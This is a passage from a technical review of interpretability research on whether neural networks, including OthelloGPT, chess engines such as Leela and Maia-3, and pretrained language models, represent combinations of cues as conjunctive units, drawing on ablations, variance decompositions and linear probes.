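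*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, defines a more complete rule that takes the discs' colours into account. The rule is true when a given number of one player's discs lie in a given direction, followed by a disc of the other player. Each such rule is a conjunction of several cues, so it is false if any of them is missing.

The clearest test examined neurons that help choose moves. There are 1,036 patterns (lines of discs next to an empty square) that make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. Researchers counted each neuron as on when its activation passed a threshold, then compared it with groups of patterns that make the same move legal. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 only if the neuron is on for every board with at least one pattern in the group and off for all others. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons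 scored above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. In three of the layers, such neurons covered about 75% of all patterns.

This is better evidence for conjunctive units than a list of strongly activating inputs, because random games produce many boards with only part of a pattern, and a neuron that responded to the parts could not score 0.99. The neurons therefore meet the second criterion for a chunk, that a unit stays inactive for the parts alone, at least at the chosen threshold. A typical neuron represents "this square is legal for one of these reasons" rather than an individual pattern, so it combines cues with AND and then combines the patterns with OR.

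Ablation shows that the network uses these neurons, though each has only a small effect. Removing one in layers 3 to 6 (counting from 0) lowered the predicted probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03%. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves. A plausible reason is that moves in the training games were chosen at random, so the network had to learn to give all legal moves similar probabilities.

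These neurons match single rules more cleanly than any Newgas found in networks trained on pairs of cues. Those networks did not represent pairs with their own neurons, even when they had enough neurons to do so. One difference is that OthelloGPT must produce a separate answer for each square, and a modest number of patterns decides each answer. It may also have far more capacity than Othello requires, since networks of the same size can learn chess. Neurons for single rules could be less common in networks that have more to store.

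### Chess pieces in combination

Chess is useful here because we know something about the chunks that human players use. Most studies of chess networks, however, have looked for concepts or plans rather than chunks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) summarises an early one, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The study used probes to read human concepts from its layers at different stages of training. The "bishop pair", which means that a player still has both bishops, was clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers.

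Having two bishops is a concept about two pieces, but it doesn't need a unit of its own. A readout that counts the bishops and checks whether there are two would work on an additive code.

A network may work out something complicated about a position without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that Leela represents later moves of a winning line before choosing the first. Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which passes the activations after each layer straight to the part of the network that selects a move, to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. Steering the network away from safe play recovered the right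 move in 71.7% of them. The study concerns future moves rather than arrangements of pieces, but a network may also fail to act on a combination that we can read from a middle layer.

Someone who examined only single neurons in the chess network Leela would miss much of what it represents consistently. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Leela's neurons with the features of a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to imitate one layer using only a few active features at a time. Three chess players rated the consistency of the positions that activated each neuron or feature from 1 to 5. The transcoder's features averaged 4.15 and the neurons 2.05.

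Lin and colleagues then wrote a chess rule for each selected feature and checked it against positions from real games. Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of cases covered by the rule where the feature is active. The features below come from their results. A skewer is an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it.

| Rule for the feature | Precision | Recall |
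|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight is on the square | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture an opposing piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The two queens can capture each other | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A skewer threatens the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision matters more than recall for identifying a chunk, because a feature that requires the whole combination should rarely be active without it. The pawn-capture feature has high precision, and a pawn capture does involve two pieces in a particular relation. The skewer feature is less convincing, because more than a quarter of its activations occur where the rule finds no skewer. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to features that each cover only some cases of a broad rule, and a feature for one type of skewer could still be a unit for a combination. They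 chose these examples because they could interpret them, so the table doesn't show how common such features are.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report features for forks and pins in Maia-3, a network of related design that predicts the moves human players of a given strength would make. A *fork* is a move that attacks two pieces at once, and a *pin* stops a piece from moving because that piece shields a more valuable one. Both depend on several pieces. But to show that a fork feature is conjunctive, we would have to remove one of the two attacked pieces and see whether the feature stops activating.

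### The closest thing to a chunk test in chess

Litman, in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), a self-published post, did something similar with the moves of Maia-3, though not with its features. He took positions in which a knight can attack the king and queen together, and edited them. Removing the queen leaves a move that only gives check. Relocating the king leaves a move that only attacks the queen. A fourth version has neither. For each version he recorded the move's *logit*, the score that the network gives a move before turning scores into probabilities, and computed

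interaction = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

This is the interaction term from the first criterion, measured on one output. Litman expected it to be positive because forks are rare and valuable, and under superposition such combinations might be more likely to get a separate feature. Instead, it stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits only at the end. He concluded that Maia-3 mostly assembles a fork from its parts.

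The late rise may not be negligible. If the other moves' scores stay the same, an extra 1.5 logits makes the fork about 4.5 times as likely relative to each of them. Litman left open whether the rise was significant. He also read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which detects only what already points towards an output, so it would miss a direction for "fork" that later layers had yet to translate into a move. The near-zero interaction is therefore good evidence about the move's score but much weaker evidence about the activations.

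Litman also looked for the part of Maia-3 responsible for forks. One attention head (a component that moves information between squares) seemed to be a fork detector. Ablating it changed the network's top choice from the fork to another move in 62 of 100 positions. Ablating any other head in that layer did so in at most 11.

A month later, in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, he found that it was not. When a pawn made the same fork, ablating the head changed the score by only 0.10 logits on average. The head also affected many knight moves that forked nothing. It lowered the scores of bad knight moves and raised those of good ones. Apart from forks of king and queen, the largest effect was on bad moves that created no threat. Ablating the head raised their scores by 0.78 logits. Every position in the original experiment had involved a knight move, so the results could not distinguish a head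 that responds to forks from one that grades knight moves. Ablation showed that the head mattered for forks, but could not show what else it did.

Litman's later paper on playing strength seems to support the opposite conclusion. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, and at higher ratings the attention heads that matter for a move lie deeper in the network. For knight forks, the average depth increased by 0.86 layers, more than the combined increases for check alone (0.40) and the queen attack alone (0.34). Litman considers this consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of check and queen attack.

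I think that inference would be too quick, and the

 result for rooks speaks against it: a rook fork shifted by 0.52 layers, less than the 0.34 and 0.29 of its two parts together. Average depth also isn't a quantity that should add up. If the fork used the heads for check and the heads for the queen attack and nothing else, its average depth would lie somewhere between theirs, and nothing would make its shift equal the sum of their shifts.

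None of these chess experiments is a full test for chunks. Litman's comparison of four boards comes closest, because it shows the network each part without the other, but it tests a tactic rather than a familiar arrangement. A fork is a fork on any squares, including ones where the network has never seen it, whereas the human chunks that Chase and Simon measured were groups of pieces that players had seen many times. To test for such chunks, an experimenter would need to compare common groups, such as the pawns in front of a castled king, with rare groups of the same size, and check whether only the common ones have an interaction term. Shuffled boards would be a useful control if the experimenter also checks each piece alone, since a network may handle a shuffled board badly for many reasons unrelated to chunks.

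## Splitting activations into additive parts and interactions

Litman's comparison of four chess boards is the smallest case of a general method called *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. An experimenter shows a network every combination of two cues, averages the activations for each combination, and splits each average into a part for each cue and a remainder specific to that combination. The method works for single numbers, such as the score of a chess move, and for whole activation vectors.

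### The decomposition

The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb. Let M[i, c] be a network's average activation for word i when it belongs to grammatical class c. This average is the sum of four parts:

M[i, c] = mean + item effect(i) + class effect(c) + interaction(i, c)

- The mean is the average of M over all words and classes.
- The item effect of "walk" is the average of M for "walk" over both classes, minus the mean.
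- The class effect of "verb" is the average of M over all words used as verbs, minus the mean.
- The interaction is what remains of M[i, c] after we subtract the other three parts.

The equation holds for any network because the interaction is defined as whatever the other parts leave over, but the size of the interaction differs between networks. If the activation for "walk" as a verb is just "walk" plus "verb", the interaction is zero. Under an additive code, the interaction is zero for every word.

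To find the interaction's share, we square the lengths of the two cues' effects and of the interaction, add up each one's squares over all combinations of cues, and divide the interaction's total by the sum of the three totals. For a single neuron, the vectors are numbers. Suppose a neuron's response is 0 when neither cue is present, 1 to A alone, 1 to B alone and 4 to both.

| Cues present | Response | Mean | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction |
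|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 1.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The squares add up to 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for the interaction, so the interaction's share is 1/9. Litman's formula gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the same responses, which is four times the 0.5 in the table. The two measures are zero in the same cases.

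### How large a share a conjunctive unit has

A pure conjunctive neuron responds 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, yet the interaction's share of its response is only 1/3. Its mean response is 0.25, and the effect of A, the effect of B and the interaction are each 0.25 in size. The single cues account for the other 2/3 because each one predicts the response. For example, the neuron's average response is 0.5 when A is present and 0 when A is absent.

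The share also depends on how often the cues occur. With α and β again 1 for a cue that is present and 0 otherwise, let each cue be present with probability p, independently of the other. The neuron's response is αβ, which we can write as

αβ = p² + p(α − p) + p(β − p) + (α − p)(β − p)

These four terms are the mean, the effect of A, the effect of B and the interaction. The variance is p³(1 − p) for each cue and p²(1 − p)² for the interaction, and the interaction's share works out as

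(1 − p) / (1 + p)

The interaction's share of the variance depends on how often the cues occur, even for the same neuron. It is 33% when each cue is present in half of the inputs (p = 0.5), as in the example, 82% when each is present in a tenth, and 5% when each is present in nine tenths.

In a whole activation, each cue also has its own direction, which lowers the interaction share further. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, and each cue is present in half of the test inputs. The interaction share is then 0 for an additive code, 1/3 for replacement, and only 1/11 for an additive code plus a conjunctive unit, so a small share doesn't rule out a conjunctive unit.

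A large interaction share doesn't establish that a unit is specific to the combination either. A neuron for "A or B but not both" has responses of 0 to neither cue, 1 to A alone, 1 to B alone and 0 to both. Neither cue has any effect on average, so the neuron's interaction share is 100%, yet it responds to each cue alone and not to the pair. The share measures how far the responses are from a sum, so we still have to look at the separate responses to test for specificity.

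### Small interactions in networks trained on additive languages

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition to ask whether language models represent "walk" as a verb as more than "walk" plus "verb". Linguists debate a similar question about people. On one view, speakers need to store a combination whole only when its meaning or behaviour is irregular, as with idioms. Usage-based theories hold that speakers also store frequent combinations whole, even when they are regular.

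Separating the two explanations in a network requires a language whose combinations are known to be regular, so Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages. Each language had 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts, and each form occurred 24 times in each class, always in a different context. The form, class and context together determined how likely each of 600 tokens was to come next. Each token's score was a weighted sum of four parts, one each for the form, the class, the combination of form and class, and the context. When the combination's weight was zero, the scores were purely additive in form and class.

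The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 neurons on these languages, 37,800 runs in all, and decomposed the hidden layer's activations. They first had to account for noise in the averages. The average for a form in a class comes from only 24 contexts, so it is slightly off. Because the interaction is a remainder, these errors end up in it, and even a network with no interaction would seem to have one.

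To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues divided the contexts into two halves and did the decomposition separately on each. If one component of the interaction has true value g, the halves give the estimates g + e₁ and g + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors that average zero. The square of one estimate overstates g² on average by the variance of its error. The product of the two estimates is g² + g(e₁ + e₂) + e₁e₂, which averages to g². They used this product in place of the square, and repeated the division 200 times to get an interval for each share.

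They tested the method on vectors they had constructed by hand. When the true interaction was zero, the 95% interval excluded zero in about 5% of cases, as it should. The method also correctly estimated an interaction share of 10%, even when the activations varied 50 times as much between contexts as between words and classes.

In the trained networks, the interaction's share rose with the weight of the combination in the language and with the width of the hidden layer. Narrow layers lost much of the interaction when it required more directions than they had. This fits Newgas's finding that some networks use an additive solution instead when neurons are scarce.

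Activations also showed interactions even for languages that had none. When the hidden neurons used a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero, the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs instead of 5%. These interactions were small, with a median share of 0.56% in the widest layer. Networks without the ReLU could not form interactions because they only add cues and rescale them by fixed amounts, which always gives another sum.

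A ReLU can produce an interaction from an additive input. Suppose a neuron receives α + β − 0.5. The four inputs give −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the ReLU changes −0.5 to 0. Litman's formula then gives 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, whereas without the ReLU it would give 0. The language doesn't require this interaction, and later weights can cancel it.

This supports part of the usage-based view, since something specific to a combination can arise without any irregularity. But it also means that a non-zero interaction is weak evidence for chunks by itself. We should expect some interaction in any network with neurons like these, so the strength of the evidence depends on how large the interaction is and how the network uses it.

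### Nouns, verbs, subjects and objects

Houghton and colleagues then applied the same decomposition to six pretrained language models. Three are Pythia models from 2023, trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The other three, the OPT-BabyLM models, were trained on 20 passes through 100 million words of the kind children encounter. All six are small by current standards, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

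The test words were 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each occurred at least ten times in each of its two classes, in a collection of about 41,000 English sentences. The shares below are for the deepest layer.

| Comparison | Models | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | OPT-BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
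| Noun or verb | Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 24–25% |
| Subject or object | OPT-BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject or object | Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

These shares exclude the variation between contexts, which accounted for 56% to 72% of the total variation in the activations. The interaction made up only 2% to 8% of the total. The interaction's share was below 1% at the input layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its class, and it grew with depth.

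A rough calculation gives a point of comparison for the figures in the table. Suppose every word, every class and every combination of the two had its own direction, all perpendicular and equally strong. With many words and two classes, the word effect would have a share of about 60%, the class effect 20% and the interaction 20%. The Pythia models' interaction share for nouns and verbs is 24% to 25%, which is large enough for a model with a unit for each combination. A share of that size isn't specific to such a model, though, because "book" means different things as a noun and as a verb, and any network that represents both meanings will have an interaction there. A word's meaning changes less between subject and object, which may be why those interactions are smaller.

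The interaction could also come from the preceding words, since nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". To check this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the activation at a word from the activation just before it, using only words outside the test set. They then computed the interaction in the predicted activations. In the deepest layer, this accounted for 8% to 21% of the real interaction, and using a nonlinear map changed the figure by at most three percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore depends on the word itself.

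To test what the interaction contains, the researchers took each word separately and removed the direction that separates the two classes for all words. They then trained a probe to distinguish the word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 94% of the time in the largest Pythia model and 90% in the largest OPT-BabyLM model. For subjects and objects, the figures were 84% and 80%. Guessing would give 50%, and a control with shuffled labels was within two points of that. The difference between a word's two uses is therefore not just a larger or smaller step along a common noun–verb direction. Some of the accuracy may still come from context, because the probe used individual occurrences, which carry traces of the surrounding text.

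Houghton and colleagues did not run two experiments needed to tell whether the models form chunks: removing the interaction to see whether the models' predictions change, and comparing common combinations with rare ones. The second matters because familiarity distinguishes a chunk from any other combination.

### Orderly interactions that do not affect the answer

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, did remove interactions, in a task where the correct answer depends on a combination. In a typical prompt, a conference lasts from January 13 to March 13, the same time as from May 13 to a month that the model has to supply. If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is

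D = C + (B − A)

where counting continues from December to January. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024 with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Arora and colleagues gave it all 1,728 combinations of three months in ten different wordings. When the three months were different, the correct answer was the model's first choice in 62% of prompts and among its first three in 85%. They used the second figure to measure performance.

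With three cues, A, B and C, the decomposition has eight parts: the mean, three single effects, three interactions between pairs, and one interaction among all three. The interaction between A and B, for a given value of each, is the average activation over all values of C, minus the mean and the single effects of A and B. The three-way interaction is what remains of the activation after subtracting the other seven parts.

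This task is well suited to the method because the difference between two months has no additive part. Place the months on a circle, with A at angle a and B at angle b. One coordinate of the difference is

cos(b − a) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

For any fixed A, this averages to zero over all values of B, so A has no effect of its own, and neither does B. The interaction therefore accounts for all the variance in a representation of the difference, compared with one third for an AND neuron. If the model represents B − A at all, it must do so in the interaction between A and B. For the same reason, it must represent the answer in the three-way interaction.

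Arora and colleagues measured how well each interaction matched the relevant quantity, such as the difference between two months. January and March are as far apart as April and June, so if only the difference matters, both pairs should have the same interaction vector. They averaged the vectors over all pairs with the same difference and calculated how much of the total squared length remained. For random vectors, about 9% would remain. In the middle layers, the figure was much higher for all three pair interactions, and each was organised by the difference between its two months. The three-way interaction became organised by the answer fairly abruptly, at layers 17 and 18.

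They then changed the activation at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. They either subtracted an interaction and left everything else unchanged, or kept only that interaction and the mean.

| Interaction | After removal | With only this interaction and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Largest drop in accuracy around layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls |
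| B and C | Hardly any change | Accuracy falls sharply around layers 14 to 15 |
| C and A | Hardly any change | Accuracy falls sharply around layers 14 to 15 |
| A, B and C | Sharp drop after layer 17 | Accuracy after layer 17 is higher than in the intact model |

The interactions of B with C and of C with A were well organised, but removing them made almost no difference to the answer. The result for C and A is more informative because the answer can be written as B + (C − A). The model represented C − A and could have used it as the intermediate step, but it apparently used B − A instead.

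The unused interactions were also weaker, which may be part of the reason, since removing shorter vectors changes the activation less. At layer 15, in one wording and excluding pairs of identical months, the vectors for A and B had an average length of about 3.3, compared with 1.2 for B and C and 1.7 for C and A.

In control experiments without the task, pairs of months that simply appeared in the same prompt could also produce interactions organised by their difference, but the three-way interaction was not organised by D. An orderly interaction between two cues can therefore arise from their presence together, without any role in a computation. Such an interaction clearly meets the first criterion for a chunk, that the combination adds something, but not the third, that the network uses it as one item.

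The third criterion does hold for the interaction between A and B. Removing this interaction at layer 15 also prevented the three-way interaction from forming later, so the model seems to compute the gap between the months first and then use it to compute the answer. Subtracting the vector for the original gap and adding the vector for a different one moved the answer by the corresponding number of months. This worked best in layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, the vectors for the answer had more effect.

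The interaction is nevertheless a poor candidate for a chunk, because it is hardly specific to the two months. When Arora and colleagues replaced it with the interaction from prompts about hours of the day, the model still gave the right month. The interaction represents a relation that holds between many pairs, much as a chess fork can occur on any squares. A unit specific to "January to March" would be in the part that the averaging discards, which is the remaining variation among vectors for pairs with the same difference.

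Pair interactions also appeared before three-way interactions in six other models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and with weekdays and musical notes. In the Gemma models, the change was spread over several layers. Studying larger combinations this way would take many more prompts, because each added month multiplies the number by twelve. Three months need 1,728 prompts per wording, and four would need 20,736.

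### When the output depends on the combination

Interactions are easier to predict in small networks whose task we know completely. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers on sequences, each generated by one of three hidden sources. In one version of the task, the sources were three biased dice, and each sequence was a series of rolls of one die. In another, they were three Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities.

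The two cues here are the source of the sequence and the current token. Yan and colleagues tested whether the activation is the sum of the mean, a *task vector* for the source and a vector for the token. At the end of a long sequence, when the network has had enough tokens to identify the source, the interaction accounted for the following shares of the differences between the average activations.

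| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The contrast follows from what each task requires. Once the network has identified the die, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, so the network has nothing to combine. With Markov chains, the correct prediction is different for each combination of chain and symbol. If the 18 combinations had unrelated vectors, the interaction's share would be about 59%. This is because there are 17 independent differences between the vectors, and sources account for 2 of them, tokens for 5 and the interaction for 10. The correct predictions are unrelated in this sense, since the probabilities for each combination were drawn at random, and the interaction's share in the last layer is 51%, not far below 59%.

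In the third version of the task, linear regression, each source is a set of weights that the network has to multiply by the current input. The interaction was below 0.1% in layers 4 and 6 of 16 and rose to 11.7% in layer 14.

In all three tasks, the early layers have a nearly additive code, and a large interaction appears only in the later layers, and only where the prediction requires it. The additive part also affects the predictions. When Yan and colleagues replaced the network's own task vector with a chosen mixture of the three, its predictions moved towards those the mixture implies, closing about three quarters of the gap in the dice and Markov tasks.

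These results also suggest caution in interpreting interactions in the last layers of any network. A network that predicts well must produce different outputs for combinations that require them, so an interaction just before the output may only reflect the prediction. If an interaction in a middle layer affects later steps, as the one between A and B does in the months task, it is better evidence that the network has formed a representation it later uses.

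### Non-additive activations without a unit

Rescaling activations to a standard length of 1 is enough to make a sum of cues non-additive. Two perpendicular cues of length 1 shrink to about 0.71 each when they appear together, and four shrink to 0.5 each.

Applying Litman's formula to the pair gives (0.71, 0.71) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (−0.29, −0.29). If each cue is present in half the inputs, the interaction accounts for about 3% of the variance. This is less than the 1/11 for a conjunctive unit as strong as its cues, but several times larger than the typical interaction that Houghton and colleagues found in additive languages.

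The direction of the interaction can help distinguish the two cases. Rescaling adds no new direction, so the interaction it creates lies along the directions of the cues, or along the mean if the activation has a large constant part. A conjunctive unit usually has its own direction. In the six pretrained models, Houghton and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of the interaction lay outside the space spanned by the word and class effects. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to account for most of the interaction, although it could still contribute along the direction of the mean, which that space does not include.

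Whether responses are additive also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the response is 1 with neither cue, 2 with either cue alone and 4 with both. The interaction is then 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If we take logarithms to base 2, the responses become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0. Measuring interactions in a network's output probabilities can therefore give a different result from measuring them in the scores used to compute those probabilities.

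A last source of false positives is variation unrelated to the cues. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied text generators that work through a *concept code*, a short vector that an encoder computes from a text. It tested them mainly on restaurant reviews with four labelled attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. A model that added up one vector per attribute explained only 31.7% to 47.6% of the variance in the code. The rest, more than half, is not necessarily due to combinations of attributes, because it may include variation unrelated to any of them.

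Bing and Shao attribute it mainly to the encoder, whose code varies from one review to the next even when all four attributes are the same. One of their reasons is that the attributes are statistically independent in the data. This is weak support, because a network can compute a conjunction of independent cues, as the AND neuron with independent cues did. Their other evidence is stronger. Adding an explicit interaction term brought no reliable improvement in either of the two models where they tried it. In one model, the code also varied more between reviews with the same attributes (an average standard deviation of 0.43) than between the averages for different combinations (0.33).

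Squaring these figures gives 0.18 and 0.11, so roughly 63% of the variance is between reviews that share all their attributes. The additive model left 52% to 68% of the variance unexplained across the networks, so there may be little left for interactions to explain. The estimate is rough because it starts from averages over the dimensions of the code. A direct measurement would split the reviews for each combination into two halves, as Houghton and colleagues did with contexts, and keep only the part of the remainder that appears in both halves.

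## Probes and generalisation tests for combined cues

Analysis of variance measures how much of an activation is specific to a combination, while a probe tests whether a simple readout can recover the combination from the activation. A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares the sum with a threshold, much as a neuron in the next layer could. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as "A is present", and test it on new ones.

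### "A and B" against exclusive-or

A linear probe that detects "A and B" is weak evidence that a network represents the combination as a single unit, because the probe can also succeed by adding separate signals for A and B and applying a threshold to the sum.

The probe still does well when the cues vary in strength. Suppose each strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a cue counts as present above 0.5. No linear readout detects the pair perfectly, but adding the two strengths and using the best threshold, 4/3, gives the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "no".

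Exclusive-or is a harder test, because no threshold on a weighted sum of the cues can compute it. If the code is additive, a linear probe can get at most three of the four conditions right, for example by detecting "A or B", which gives 75% accuracy if the conditions are equally common. If a linear probe does clearly better than that, the code contains an interaction between the cues.

The interaction may be tiny and need not come from a conjunctive unit. Suppose cues A and B each add 1 along their own axis, a third axis is always 1, and the network rescales every activation to length 1. "Neither" is then (0, 0, 1), A alone is (0.71, 0, 0.71), B alone is (0, 0.71, 0.71) and both together are (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The weighted sum x + y + 2.73z is 2.73 for "neither" and "both", and 2.64 for each cue alone. A linear probe can therefore read exclusive-or from a rescaled sum if there is almost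 no noise.

### Exclusive-ors of unrelated cues in a language model

Rohin Shah suggested that when two cues are linearly readable from a language model, their exclusive-or often is too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Samuel Marks found this hard to believe and set out to disprove it, but his experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) supported it.

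He used Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, and 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations. He put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. The cues were whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. He trained the probes on 80% of the statements, using the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, and tested them on the rest.

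In every case Marks tried, probes detected the exclusive-or of the two cues perfectly or almost perfectly. One case used "Alice" and "not", a pair chosen because their exclusive-or has no natural meaning. Another used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a probe could have fitted any labels on the roughly 2,400 training statements, but that would not explain its success on statements outside the training set.

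As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two no longer beat the 75% that comes from predicting it with "or". The shuffled network still rescales its activations, so rescaling alone doesn't explain the original result. The control also counts against the idea that any large random network makes such combinations readable. Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers may still apply to networks that are wide enough and have sparse inputs.

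Checks by other people gave mixed results. One commenter tested the combination of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for the separate cues were over 90% accurate, but probes for their exclusive-or reached at most 75%. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, exclusive-or probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Another commenter, Fabien, could read exclusive-or from small random networks only when the input contained many copies of each cue. The result for Llama-2-13B is strong for short, uniform statements, but it doesn't establish a rule for all models or all pairs of cues.

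The discussion produced several explanations:

- **Interference.** A commenter called Hoagy suggested that the model represents A slightly differently when B is present. For example, the same attention heads may carry information about both cues, and these compete for a limited amount of attention.
- **Many weak correlates.** The model may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with "A and B", and a probe can add them up. Marks leaned towards this explanation, though he found it surprising that the features would give nearly perfect accuracy.
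- **Usefulness.** If A, B and their exclusive-or are all linearly readable, so is every other logical function of the two. Early layers might compute many combinations before the model can tell which ones it will need.
- **A by-product of other logic.** A commenter who had studied a toy model argued that circuits learned for one logical operation on two cues make the others readable too.

Hoagy's explanation still involves an interaction between A and B. If the vector for A is a without B and a′ with B, the interaction term is a′ − a. But the network doesn't have to use that difference as a unit for the pair.

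A network with many cues cannot make every exclusive-or linearly readable. There are about 2ⁿ exclusive-ors of n cues, counting those of three or more cues, and a proof in the comments shows that reading them all linearly takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B would be enough for at most 24 cues. This limit doesn't apply if only the exclusive-ors of two cues have to be readable, since 24 cues have just 276 of them.

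### Why probes still generalise

Marks was surprised partly because exclusive-or directions should interfere with ordinary probes. Suppose we train a probe for A only on inputs without B. On those inputs, A and "A or B but not both" are true in the same cases, so the probe will use both directions. When B is present, the exclusive-or is true only when A is absent, so its direction pushes the probe towards the wrong answer.

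How much this matters depends on the strengths of the two directions. Let A have strength 1 and the exclusive-or have strength x. The gap between the probe's scores for "A present" and "A absent" is proportional to 1 + x² without B and to 1 − x² with B. If x is 1, the gap disappears when B is present, and the probe performs at chance. If x is 0.5, the gap with B is 60% of the gap without B, but the probe still classifies every case correctly when there is no noise.

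In Marks's data, the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice" seemed weaker than either cue alone. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the directions of largest and third-largest variation, while their exclusive-or showed up only from about the sixth direction onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones.

### Three measures from neuroscience

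Neuroscientists use this kind of transfer to study how groups of neurons represent combinations. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used three measures, all of which we can calculate for two cues and four conditions.

*Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a probe for A on conditions it was not trained on. We train the probe to separate "neither" from "A only" and test it on "B only" and "both". We then swap the training and test conditions and average the two accuracies. An ordinary test is much weaker because it uses new examples of the conditions used in training.

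The *parallelism score* compares coding directions without training a probe. The step from "neither" to "A only" is one coding direction for A, and the step from "B only" to "both" is another. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

*Shattering dimensionality* measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear probe can separate. Two binary cues, A and B, give four conditions, which split into two pairs in three ways, by A, by B or by their exclusive-or. The score is the probe's average accuracy over all three.

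The table gives the scores without noise. All directions are perpendicular, and all have strength 1 except the conjunctive unit in the second row, which has strength 0.5.

| Code | Parallelism for A | Cross-condition accuracy for A | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (a + b) | 1 | 100% | 83–92% |
| Additive plus a weaker conjunctive unit | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Replacement (c alone for the pair) | 0 | 50% | 100% |
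| A separate unit for each of the four conditions | 0 | 50% | 100% |

The range for the additive code depends on whether the exclusive-or probe performs at chance or learns the "or" solution. The other codes let a probe learn every grouping, but of these, only the mixture also lets a probe for A generalise.

The fourth criterion for a chunk requires this test because it shows whether a part becomes less accessible inside the combination. A low score is evidence for replacement, but a high score doesn't rule out a conjunctive unit. If the conjunctive unit in the mixture were stronger than the cues, a probe trained with B present would rely too much on that unit and miss A when B was absent. Its average accuracy would fall to 75%.

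In the mixture, the distance between the two groups is 1 for A but only 0.24 for exclusive-or. Moderate noise could therefore hide the conjunctive unit and make the code look additive.

Accuracy well below 50% on a generalisation test means that the coding direction reverses. A neuron that responds only to the exclusive-or of two cues would have a parallelism score of −1. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a partial reversal in people who chased prey on a screen. A probe trained to tell left from right for the player's own position was 73% accurate for the prey the player was chasing and 32% accurate for the other prey. Both figures were far from those obtained with shuffled labels.

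### Brain recordings show a mixture

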